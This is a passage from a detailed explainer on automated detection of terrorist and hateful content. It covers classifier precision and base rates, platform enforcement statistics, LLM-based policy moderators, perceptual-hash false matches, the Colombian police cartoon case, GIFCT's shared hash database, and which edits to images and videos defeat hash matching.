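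| ISIS videos per million uploads | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 50 | 2% |

The tool is the same in every row. On a file host that ISIS supporters favour, nearly every flag might be correct. On an ordinary video site with one ISIS video per million uploads, the tool would raise about 50 false alarms for each ISIS video it caught. A reviewer could check those 51 flagged videos fairly quickly, so the tool might still be useful. But a duty to stop propaganda before publication might encourage the site to block every flagged upload automatically, and then nearly everything it blocked would be innocent.

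The figure of 50 false alarms may be too low for some sites. Most randomly selected videos have nothing to do with ISIS and are easy to dismiss, but a site that hosts a lot of war reporting would have many more innocent videos with ISIS flags and chants. The announcement gave no details of the test videos. The 94% figure might also fall once ISIS changed the style of its videos.

### What Facebook and YouTube reported

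Facebook acted on 1.9 million items related to ISIS, al-Qaeda and their affiliates in the first quarter of 2018, 9.4 million in the second and 3 million in the third. According to Fishman (2019), who worked on the company's counterterrorism policy, Facebook learned of only 41,000 of these 14.3 million items through outside reports, mostly from users, so it found about 99.7% itself. The totals do not measure how well its classifier worked, because they also include items found by matching or by reviewers. Most of the second quarter's removals were old material that Facebook had gone back to look for.

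YouTube removed more than 150,000 videos for violent extremism between June and December 2017. According to Wojcicki, machine learning was helping reviewers remove nearly five times as many videos as before, and YouTube took down almost half of the violent extremist material within two hours of upload. Its staff reviewed about 13 videos by hand for each one removed, though some reviews served mainly to train the models. In the last quarter of 2017, YouTube removed more than 8 million videos of all kinds. Fortune (2018) reported that machines flagged over 83% of them, but most were spam or pornography.

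A company's *proactive rate* is the share of the items it acted on that it found before any user reported them. According to Meta's *Proactive rate*, this measure is not recall, because it leaves out violations that neither the company nor its users found. Facebook's 99% figure from 2017 is not recall either, for the same reason.

The rate also doesn't measure how long an item stayed up. In early 2018, Facebook's tools for finding old terrorist material found more than 600,000 items that had been on the site for a median of 970 days, according to Bickert and Fishman. Users had reported only about 1% of everything Facebook acted on that quarter, so nearly all of these items must have counted as proactive finds and improved the rate despite the delay.

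The rate can rise without any improvement in detection. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, and its software catches them all. Discouraging user reports also raises the rate. Internal documents showed that changes Facebook made around 2019 reduced complaints about hate speech and so inflated the apparent success of its software (Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, summarising an investigation by The Wall Street Journal).

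Those documents also contain an estimate much closer to recall. In March 2021 a team of Facebook employees estimated that the company's automated systems were removing posts that accounted for 3% to 5% of hate speech views on the platform. Facebook's published proactive rate for hate speech that year was over 97%. Both figures can be correct, because the proactive rate describes only the posts that Facebook removed, while the team's estimate compares those posts with all the hate speech that people saw.

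Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, replied for the company that it not only removed posts but also showed doubtful ones to fewer people. He preferred to measure *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to forbidden content, which Facebook put at 0.05% for hate speech. Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because it includes what the company missed. But it also falls when people post less hate speech, so it does not measure recall. Facebook's recall may have been much higher for terrorist material than for hate speech, since matching can catch copies of known propaganda. Still, Bickert and Fishman admitted in April 2018 that researchers regularly found terrorist material Facebook's technology had missed.

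### Models that read the policy

A newer method gives a language model the written policy and the item, and asks whether the item violates the policy. If a platform decides to allow news footage of attacks, it can add a sentence to the policy instead of relabeling thousands of examples and retraining a classifier.

OpenAI released two gpt-oss-safeguard models for this purpose on 29 October 2025. They handle only text and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A developer supplies a policy and a post, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The developer can read the reasoning and reword the policy if the label seems wrong. The reasoning is only a rough guide, since it can contain invented material and may not reflect the policy, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025).

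Training and testing these models still involves human labels. The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that the company trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. A platform also needs its own labelled posts to check whether the model applies the policy as intended.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. It counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under every policy.

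| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---:|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, on which the larger version is based | 32.5% |

These numbers look worse than they are, because a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative and suggests that the additional training helped considerably.

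OpenAI also reported results as *F1 scores*. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on a set of moderation examples that OpenAI had published in 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot. The technical report also lists a score of 92.3% for extremism, but this measures how often the model avoided unsafe answers when used as a chatbot, not how well it detects extremist posts. OpenAI published no separate detection result for extremism.

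The older kind of classifier remains useful. OpenAI found that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and reasoning about every post on a large platform would be slow and expensive. In some areas, including biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and passes only what it flags to Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. Violations that the first classifier misses never reach Safety Reasoner, so if the classifier catches 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

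### Tests on real posts

The 2026 studies of such models test them on hate speech or on harmful posts in general, so they are only indirect evidence about terrorist material. Majumdar and colleagues hand-labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts, which contained text and often images. They drew 1,000 of these at random from the whole platform and judged 2.7% of that sample unsafe. They then gave several models Bluesky's rules, with detailed instructions and exceptions.

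| System, on random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found far more unsafe posts than Bluesky did, but close to half of the posts flagged by even the best one were innocent. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only 27 posts, 2.7% of the 1,000 sampled. On another 1,000 posts, which Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, Gemini 3.5 reached a precision of 0.88. Its precision was higher on this group because 84% of the posts were unsafe. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly two thirds of the innocent posts in this group, which were harder cases, compared with about 1.5% of the innocent random posts.

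Detailed rules made the models flag fewer posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. Giving Gemini 3.5 examples of past decisions worked about as well but cost nearly three times as much. Even with written rules, using Gemini 3.5 to label the 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, or about a cent each. At that price, labelling a billion posts would cost about $10 million.

Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen users' messages to AI models and the models' replies. With its original categories, it flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news media and governments, all of which the researchers had judged safe. Giving it Bluesky's policy cut this to 4.5%, but it still performed worse than the general model it was based on.

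Longer instructions do not always help. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested six configurations of models that choose among fixed answers, using four hate speech datasets. Supplying a dataset's own definition, or splitting it into several questions, did not reliably improve the results. One possible explanation is that Bluesky's rules contain specific exceptions, while a general definition of hate speech adds little to what a model has already learned. On one set of test cases, the best of these models available as a hosted service came within 1.6 F1 points of the best commercial language model at about 97% lower cost.

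A model with a high score may also fail to follow the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models with different definitions of "unsafe". One covers content in which sensitive expressions, including extremist ones, are explicit or dominant. Another requires the author to endorse or encourage real harm, and another requires practical instructions. A news article that reprints an ISIS speech could be unsafe under the first definition but should be safe under the other two. Models that did well on conventional labels could still fail to apply such definitions. This is a serious weakness because the method's main advantage is that a platform can change the policy by rewriting its text.

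Language models can also infer meaning that a post doesn't contain. In the TikTok study, the expert agreed with the annotators' majority on 88% of comments but with a language model on only 76%. In some ambiguous comments, the model wrongly inferred a reference to immigrants.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) used a much larger sample. Three people labelled each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, about a ninth of the share of unsafe posts in the Bluesky sample. No classifier had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Many false positives were merely offensive, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it. Results were particularly poor for non-European languages.

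The scores were much better for deciding what to review first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, where roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review, moving tweets that were already attracting attention further up the queue. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate speech. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that Twitter had the technical means to remove far more than it did, but not enough reviewers.

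### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would focus automated searches on illegal and high-severity violations and rely more on user reports for less severe ones (Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025)). The automated searches still cover terrorist content and child exploitation, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. How Meta categorises a post therefore matters more than before. Its software still searches for praise of a banned group, but a hateful post that mentions no such group may stay up until somebody reports it.

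Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. By August, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since the change, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The drop in mistakes does not establish that Meta's classifiers improved, because removing less content will reduce wrongful removals even with the same software.

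Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, which were over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta measures precision by having people relabel a sample of the items it acted on (Meta's *Precision*). The figures are averages over many kinds of content and include decisions by human reviewers, so precision for terrorist content could be well above or below them.

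Meta is also replacing its older classifiers with large language models, a change it said in December 2025 would take place over the next few years, with less human review where the models do well. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, says that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Each new system must consistently outperform the existing method before replacing it. People will continue to write the policies and make the riskiest decisions, such as when to inform the police. Meta's early published results are good, but they concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. In one test, the new software found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

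Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the measuring model misses the same posts as the removal models, for example because neither recognises a new slogan, Meta's estimate of how much it missed will leave out those posts.

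## Errors from false matches, bad entries and misread context

Hash matching can lead a platform to remove a lawful upload in three ways. In a *false match*, two different pictures have hashes within the match threshold, so the software can flag a holiday photograph as a propaganda poster. A *bad entry* is an item that should never have been on the list. The software works as designed, but it finds copies of a picture that breaks no rule. In *misread context*, the entry is correct and the upload is a true copy, but the person posting it is a reporter or an archivist rather than a supporter.

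Each error needs a different remedy. A stricter threshold reduces false matches, but a bad entry has to be deleted, because exact copies of the file match at a distance of zero. Deleting the entry for a real execution video would help supporters as well as archives, so a platform that wants to tell them apart has to look at the post around the file.

A learned classifier works from labeled examples instead of a list of items, and wrong labels in those examples do similar damage to bad entries in a list. It also misjudges some posts because its score is only an estimate. It may be less accurate for some languages and groups than for others, and it gets worse as new propaganda differs more from the examples it learned from. These mistakes are scattered over thousands of unrelated posts, and no single correction removes them. A bad entry in a hash database can do a lot of harm quickly because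 it produces the same mistake every time, but deleting the entry stops the mistake.

### How often unlike images match

If PDQ hashes were random 256-bit strings, the chance of two matching would be about 10⁻³⁷, since about 10⁴⁰ of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible strings lie within a distance of 31 of any given one. A platform that compared 4.5 billion images a day with 2.4 million hashes would then expect to wait more than 10¹⁸ years for its first false match.

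The hashes of photographs are not random strings, though. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. Over these 50 million pairs, PDQ hashes differed by 128 bits on average, the same as random strings would, and the spread was almost the same too. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits. Among 50 million pairs of random strings, the chance of finding one that close is about 10⁻⁵².

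That pair may have been a correct match, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates and the two files could be versions of one photograph. The result still shows why the coin-toss model is a poor guide. The model describes typical pairs very well, but only the rare close pairs cause matches, and those depend on what people photograph and how they edit the images.

Shared design elements also make the hashes of unrelated images more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to 250,000 of the photographs, the average PDQ distance between unrelated images fell by about 5 bits. This could matter for propaganda, since a group often uses one frame or logo on many posters. But the effect was small for PDQ, and the closest of 12.5 million bordered pairs still differed in 54 bits, well outside the threshold.

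Faces cause more trouble, at least for two other algorithms. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes. If these were random, it would take about 280 trillion images to find two with the same hash, but the researchers found two different faces with the same NeuralHash after about 70,000. There were 12 such collisions in the whole set, and none in a set of photographs without people.

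PhotoDNA's results depended heavily on the threshold. The stricter of two settings suggested by earlier research matched one pair of different faces and missed 24% of the images that should have matched. The looser setting matched 32 pairs of different faces and missed 18%. These figures can't be applied directly to GIFCT's database because the researchers did not test PDQ, and celebrity portraits resemble one another more than most uploads do.

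### What the lowest published rate means

A false-match rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. The lowest rate that Scheffler and Mayer found in their review, about 3 in 100 million, comes from Apple. In 2021 the company planned to check photographs for known child abuse images as users uploaded them to iCloud, but it later dropped the plan. Apple (2021) compared 100 million innocent photographs with a list of NeuralHashes made from NCMEC's collection, and three photographs matched. The rate is therefore the chance that one innocent photograph matches anything on the list, so it would rise with a longer list. The chance that two particular pictures match would be far smaller.

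Scheffler and Mayer apply this rate to WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. The table extends their calculation to other rates.

| False matches per innocent image | Where the rate comes from | False matches a day |
|---|---|---:|
| 3 in 100 million | Apple's test | 135 |
| 1 in 10 million | another published estimate | 450 |
| 1 in 1 million | Apple's cautious planning assumption | 4,500 |
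| 1 in 1,000 | the highest rate Scheffler and Mayer cite | 4.5 million |

One person could check 135 pictures in a morning. If the platform instead blocked them automatically, it would remove about 49,000 innocent images a year and might treat the people who sent them as terrorist sympathisers. The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many real copies the platform finds, just as a classifier's precision depends on the base rate. With 10,000 real copies a day, 135 false matches would be just over 1% of all matches.

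The rate of 3 in 100 million is uncertain because it is based on only three false matches. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be between about 0.6 and 9 in 100 million, or between 28 and 395 false matches a day. Apple also found no matches among 500,000 pornographic images, but a sample of that size could easily contain none even if the rate were 100 times higher than 3 in 100 million. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a technical critique of the plan, objects that outsiders know nothing about the 100 million photographs and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of image alike. The later experiment with faces supports this objection.

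Apple planned to review an account only after about 30 matches, which would have protected users from isolated errors. GIFCT's members judge each upload on its own, so their users do not have this protection.

The European Commission has repeated an even lower estimate for PhotoDNA of one false positive in 50 billion, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace to a 2019 report by Hany Farid that gives no method for it. They consider their own results many orders of magnitude worse, but they count the share of images that match at least one other image in a large set, and this share grows with the set. Their 202,599 faces form about 20.5 billion pairs, of which one matched wrongly at the stricter setting. The older estimate is fairly close to this result if it refers to pairs, but looks far too optimistic if it refers to images checked against a whole list.

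### The Colombian police cartoon

The best-documented bad entry was in one of Meta's internal hash collections, not in GIFCT's database. Meta calls these collections Media Matching Service banks. Each bank serves a particular policy, and Meta decides whether the software deletes a matching post, covers it with a warning, or leaves it alone because the bank lists harmless items. The case went to the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to rule on disputed moderation decisions. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the case in detail.

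In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a figure on the ground. Its text was the force's name and the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but a reviewer mistakenly put it in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta used this bank to enforce its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, which also covers terrorist groups.

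In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, the software matched and removed it. The comment had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it. The user appealed, but Meta kept the comment down, this time citing its rule against incitement to violence. Two human decisions about the same harmless drawing were therefore wrong, for different reasons.

Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) won. The user in this case was evidently one of the five who lost. The 98% measures how often reviewers noticed the mistake on appeal, not the share of removals that were mistaken, since every removal of this image was a mistake. The number of removals must have been larger than 215, because not everyone appeals. Meta gave the Board the total but did not allow it to publish the figure, saying that the figure would not accurately reflect the quality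 of the banks.

Each successful appeal restored one post and left the cartoon in the bank. Meta had two safeguards against this kind of failure:

- Two reviewers had to agree before an image entered a bank for this policy. Either both of them misjudged the cartoon or the safeguard did not work as Meta described it.
- Software watched for banked items with many successful appeals. It did send an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the user's comment disappeared, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry.

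Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the Board had selected the case. It then restored the comment, about a month after taking it down, and reversed the remaining removals and related penalties. The entry had probably been causing wrongful removals for more than a month, since the appeals that triggered the alert must have come earlier.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to re-examine items with many successful appeals, set time limits for removing bad entries, and publish error rates for its banks. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted much of this but refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system would confuse people. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an item after a small number of successful appeals until someone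 reviews it again. Some teams were also building a tool to distinguish false matches from reviewers' mistaken entries.

A circuit breaker could have stopped the removals of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal. But it depends on users appealing, and many people will not dispute a decision that associates them with a dangerous organisation. It works best for a popular image, because many copies lead to many appeals, and poorly for a wrongly listed video that few people post.

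### Bad entries in the shared database

No comparable public case exists for GIFCT's database, which contains material that outsiders cannot inspect. There has, however, been a serious accusation of deliberate misuse. According to Open Rights Group's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, the adult website FanCentro filed documents claiming that its rival OnlyFans had placed hashes of performers' content in the database. A competitor's claim does not establish that this happened. If it did, the false entries were meant to harm a business and were not a reviewer's mistake.

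The database almost certainly contains some ordinary mistakes. GIFCT lists four reasons why members withdraw hashes, and two of them may involve errors. A member may find that an item does not meet the criteria during its own periodic checks or after another member disagrees with the entry. The other two reasons are that groups have changed how they use the content, which makes the hash out of date, and that the member has deleted the original file, so the hash can no longer be checked. GIFCT does not publish how many withdrawals each reason accounts for, so the fall in the number of distinct videos since 2023 does not show how many were errors.

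Even an error rate of one in a thousand would put about 400 harmless pictures and videos among the database's 408,000 distinct items. In February 2025, GIFCT announced that a working group and START, an American research consortium on terrorism, had recommended ways to improve the database's accuracy and transparency. The announcement did not include an estimate of the database's accuracy.

Apple designed a stricter safeguard for its abandoned plan. It would have used a hash only if two child safety organisations in different countries had submitted it independently. Apple could not legally inspect the child abuse images behind NCMEC's hashes, so it assumed that some entries might be wrong because of error or government pressure. Under this rule, a mistake at one organisation or an order from one government would have had no effect.

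GIFCT relies on one member's judgement to add an item. Requiring a second company to submit the same item would exclude many mistakes, but it would also exclude genuine propaganda that only one company had found. The delay would be especially harmful after an attack, when members want to share hashes within minutes. As a compromise, one company could add a hash and mark it as unconfirmed until another had checked it. Members could send matches with unconfirmed hashes to a reviewer and automatically block only matches with confirmed ones. This would help most with careless errors, since two companies might still make the same mistake about satire or an unfamiliar slogan.

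### When the same footage has different purposes

A correct database entry can lead to a wrong removal because a post's meaning depends partly on context outside the file. Four difficult uploads show how the two methods compare.

| Upload | Hash matching | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A news report containing attack footage | May match the attacker's frames and ignores the commentary | May recognise the news source, or may react mainly to the flag and the gunfire |
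| A human rights archive's unedited copy | Matches, exactly like a supporter's copy | Probably gives a high score, unless it considers who posted the video |
| A newly drawn satirical cartoon | No match, unless somebody has wrongly listed it | May take the group's symbols for support |
| A poster altered to mock the group | Matches if the alteration is small | May miss the joke and react to the original slogan |

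Hash matching handles new satire better than an archive's copy of extremist material. A better hash cannot help with the archive's copy, because the file is identical to the original and any difference is in the account, caption or purpose. A classifier can use some of that information but can also get it wrong, and supporters of extremist groups can imitate the features of a news report if they discover that doing so lowers the score.

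Platforms can also wrongly remove news that contains no footage. In January 2022 an Indian newspaper posted a link to its article about the Taliban's announcement that schools for women and girls would reopen. Meta removed the post, and the Oversight Board ruled that this was a mistake (*Meta Oversight Board*, 2022). In another case the Board examined, Meta wrongly removed a post under the same kind of rule even though the post mentioned no banned organisation or person.

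The most serious losses involve evidence of war crimes. In August 2017, two months after Google announced its extremism classifiers, YouTube removed thousands of videos of the war in Syria and closed channels that had posted them. Syrian Archive, a project that preserves such footage for investigators, was among the groups that warned about the removals, and YouTube restored some of the channels. The timing suggests that the new classifiers flagged the videos, although human reviewers may have approved some of the removals.

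Perpetrators' own recordings are often the most useful evidence, but platforms also try hardest to remove them. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that drew on videos of executions from social media. A supporter might share such a video to boast, while an investigator needs it to identify the place, the victims and the people giving orders.

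Human Rights Watch tried to measure the losses in its 2020 report *Video Unavailable*. It checked 5,396 posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that its publications had cited as evidence of abuses, and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. This is not an error rate for matching or classifiers, because researchers cannot tell from a dead link whether software, a reviewer or the uploader removed the post, and some removals may have followed the platform's rules. The figure also leaves out any video that software blocked before a researcher could see it, which becomes more likely as detection gets faster.

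A platform could remove a video of a real execution from public view but store a copy for courts, which would meet most of the investigators' needs. Journalists and relatives of missing people would still lose access, and somebody would have to decide who may see the stored copy. If the platform deletes the video instead, even a perfect appeal process may come too late, because the person who filmed the event may have lost the phone, fled or died.

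### Unequal errors and ageing classifiers

Later evidence suggests mistakes fall unevenly across languages. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to study its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of users. Meta's software also flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it was missing abuse in Hebrew while removing too much in Arabic.

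A higher rate of flags does not by itself prove that the software was less accurate. Meta bans organisations such as Hamas, which people discuss more often in Arabic, so more Arabic posts may have broken its rules. The finding about *wrongful* removals is stronger evidence of unequal treatment, but it combines software errors with those of reviewers, some of whom may not have known the relevant dialect.

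Sometimes the rule is at fault. In March 2024 the Oversight Board published an opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", which people often translate as "martyr". Meta removed posts that used it for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase. But speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as civilians in war, and a reporter may use it neutrally. A more accurate classifier would have removed more of these posts by enforcing Meta's rule more consistently, so improving it would have helped only after Meta changed the rule.

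Classifiers also lose accuracy over time. Shenkman and colleagues compare a model that fits its training examples too closely to a student who has memorised the answers to particular questions. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise a group by its black flag and a certain song. When the group stops using them, the classifier misses its new videos. Historians and documentary makers still use the old videos, so a growing share of what the classifier flags is harmless.

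To detect this decline, the platform needs fresh samples that people have labelled, including posts the classifier did not flag, because the classifier's performance on a fixed set of old test videos does not change. Hash lists age more slowly. An old hash still matches the same item, and the list becomes outdated mainly because it lacks hashes of new items.

### Whether sharing multiplies errors

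The Oversight Board warned that a bank can turn one reviewer's mistake into a very large number of wrongful removals. A database shared by many companies might spread the mistake further. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Some entries in the shared database are wrong.
2. Other members check their uploads against those entries and find copies.
3. They remove the copies without anyone judging the content afresh.
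4. When one company discovers the mistake, the others continue to act on the entry.

If all four hold, one mistake can cause removals on any service connected to the database, and a user who wins an appeal on one service may have the same post removed from another.

There is little doubt that database entries can be wrong, since people make them and about three quarters of the behavioural labels are for glorification, which requires judgement. A wrong entry can cause errors on several services, but not necessarily on all of them. GIFCT says that each company decides how to use the database, so one may ignore certain labels or set a lower threshold than another. The wrongly listed item also has to circulate on a service before the entry can do damage there.

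The third premise matters most, as an invented example shows. A company wrongly adds a cartoon's hash to the shared database and automatically removes 1,000 copies from its own service. Nine other members each receive 1,000 copies, and at those that use reviewers, the reviewers recognise the mistake nine times out of ten.

| What the nine other members do | Wrongful removals in total |
|---|---:|
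| None of them uses the entry | 1,000 |
| All nine review every match | 1,900 |
| Six review and three remove automatically | 4,600 |
| All nine remove automatically | 10,000 |

GIFCT replies that the third premise is false because each member decides independently what to do about a match. On this account, members share suggestions about where to look, and a second company's review may catch a mistake that the first would not have noticed.

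The rules let each member decide what to do with a match, but a member may choose to remove every match without reviewing it, as Facebook evidently did with copies of the Christchurch video. Reviewing every match takes the most work when an attack video is spreading fastest. Automatic blocking is also easiest to defend for items like the Christchurch video, so this example is weak evidence of how companies treat a match labelled "glorification".

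Human review may not be fully independent either. Meta told the Oversight Board that its banks can give guidance to reviewers of matched content. A reviewer who sees that another company has labelled an image as terrorist propaganda may look for reasons to agree, especially with only a few seconds to decide. In the Colombian case, 98% of appeals succeeded, which suggests that people can recognise a bad entry when they look again, but those reviewers may have been more attentive because they were considering appeals.

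It is uncertain whether a shared database makes corrections spread quickly. Withdrawing one hash should stop every member from acting on it, but only if the company that discovers the mistake reports it and the other members update their copies. Members have left feedback on only about 2% of hashes. In the Colombian case, 210 successful appeals did not lead to a correction even within one company.

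A few figures from each member would show how often the argument applies in practice. The most important are the share of matches that the company acts on before anyone reviews them, and the share of reviewed matches in which the reviewer disagrees with the entry. Both should be broken down by label and by whether GIFCT has activated its Incident Response Framework, because a single average could hide automatic removal in the cases where mistakes are likely. Members would also have to report how long they continue to act on a hash after it is withdrawn. The Counter Extremism Project complained years ago, in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, that GIFCT did not even disclose how much content its members had found or removed using the hashes.

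GIFCT could also test the system directly by adding hashes of a few harmless images to the database, posting the images on members' services, and counting how many were removed. The companies would consent to the test, but their reviewers would not be warned. To find out whether labels influence reviewers, a company could show the same matched images to two groups of staff and give only one group the label. If both groups rejected the harmless images equally often, GIFCT's claim of independent review would be much more convincing.

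## Evasion by altered copies and new material

Many people who spread terrorist propaganda try to deceive the software that screens for it. They can alter an item that platforms have already identified, make a new one, or use a service that does not screen uploads.

| What the person does | Hash matching | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a known item | Fails if the edit moves the hash past the match threshold | Often still works, because the flag or slogan survives the edit |
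| Makes a new item | Fails until somebody adds the item to the list | Works if the item resembles the training examples |
| Uploads to a service that does not screen | Never runs | Never runs |

Moving to another service takes the least skill. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) describes how Islamist extremists post the same item on several file-sharing services so that some copies outlast the removals. They prefer services they already know and ones with encryption or anonymous uploads, and do not seem to look for weak moderation. Far-right extremists use file-sharing services much less, although their use has peaked just after attacks, when they share the attacker's footage.

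Links to these copies then circulate on larger platforms. A link contains no picture or speech to check, and a link shortener also hides the address. GIFCT can store hashes of known addresses, but the same video gets a new address each time somebody re-uploads it. Mellea and G. call monitoring such links "exceptionally difficult". They recommend that companies share file names and patterns of behaviour as well as hashes, and that investigators get tools for opening suspicious links safely.

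### Which edits a hash survives

Dalins and colleagues show most clearly how much a copy can be altered before matching fails. Besides images, they edited 3,366 videos from the same police investigations and checked whether TMK+PDQF still matched them to the originals.

| Edit | Images (PDQ, threshold 30) | Videos (TMK+PDQF, threshold 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| New file format | 99.96% recognised | All recognised |
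| Heavier compression | Not tested separately | All recognised |
| Smaller picture | Nearly all recognised at 256 pixels, most at 128, many missed at 64 | All recognised at half size |
| Added text | Nearly all recognised | Most recognised |
| Large opaque logo | Just over half missed | Average score below the threshold |
| Cropping | Usually missed, even when slight | Unreliable once more than 10% is gone |
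| Rotation | Recognised only when slight | Not tested |
| Five-second title screen added | | Most missed |
| First five seconds removed | | Most recognised, except very short videos |

Both algorithms work well on pictures whose layout hasn't been changed by editing, and nearly all the edits websites make automatically to uploads leave the layout unchanged. The tests did not include added borders, which probably cause some of the same trouble as cropping because they shrink the original picture within the frame.

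Dalins and colleagues expected that adding a five-second title screen would matter less as videos got longer, but their results did not clearly show this. This is puzzling because five seconds is a tiny part of a ten-minute video and should barely change an average taken over all the frames. Removing five seconds made almost no difference to videos longer than about five minutes, as expected.

People often make the heavier edits without trying to avoid detection, although Dalins and colleagues follow Facebook in calling these edits "adversarial". A television station adds its own logo and titles, and a person who films a screen with a phone crops and tilts the picture without meaning to. A phone recording also combines several edits, whereas Dalins and colleagues tested one at a time, so matching will do worse on it than the table shows for single edits.

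Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately fool both perceptual hashes and classifiers.

### Christchurch, March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the live video had fewer than 200 views and no reports until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. Before Facebook knew of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

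Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Rosen explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that training a classifier takes many thousands of examples, and very few videos like this one existed. He added that a classifier for such attacks might also flag thousands of harmless video game broadcasts, which could cause reviewers to miss the real attack.

Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If the number was two million, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would have raised 200 false alarms a day, perhaps for months between real attacks. Facebook's roughly 15,000 reviewers could have checked that many. It was harder to get the error rate that low with almost no examples to train the classifier on.

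User reports failed partly because of how Facebook sorted them. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos. It prioritized reports about videos that had just ended only if the user reported a suicide risk. The first report about the Christchurch video arrived after the broadcast and gave a different reason, so Facebook handled it under slower procedures.

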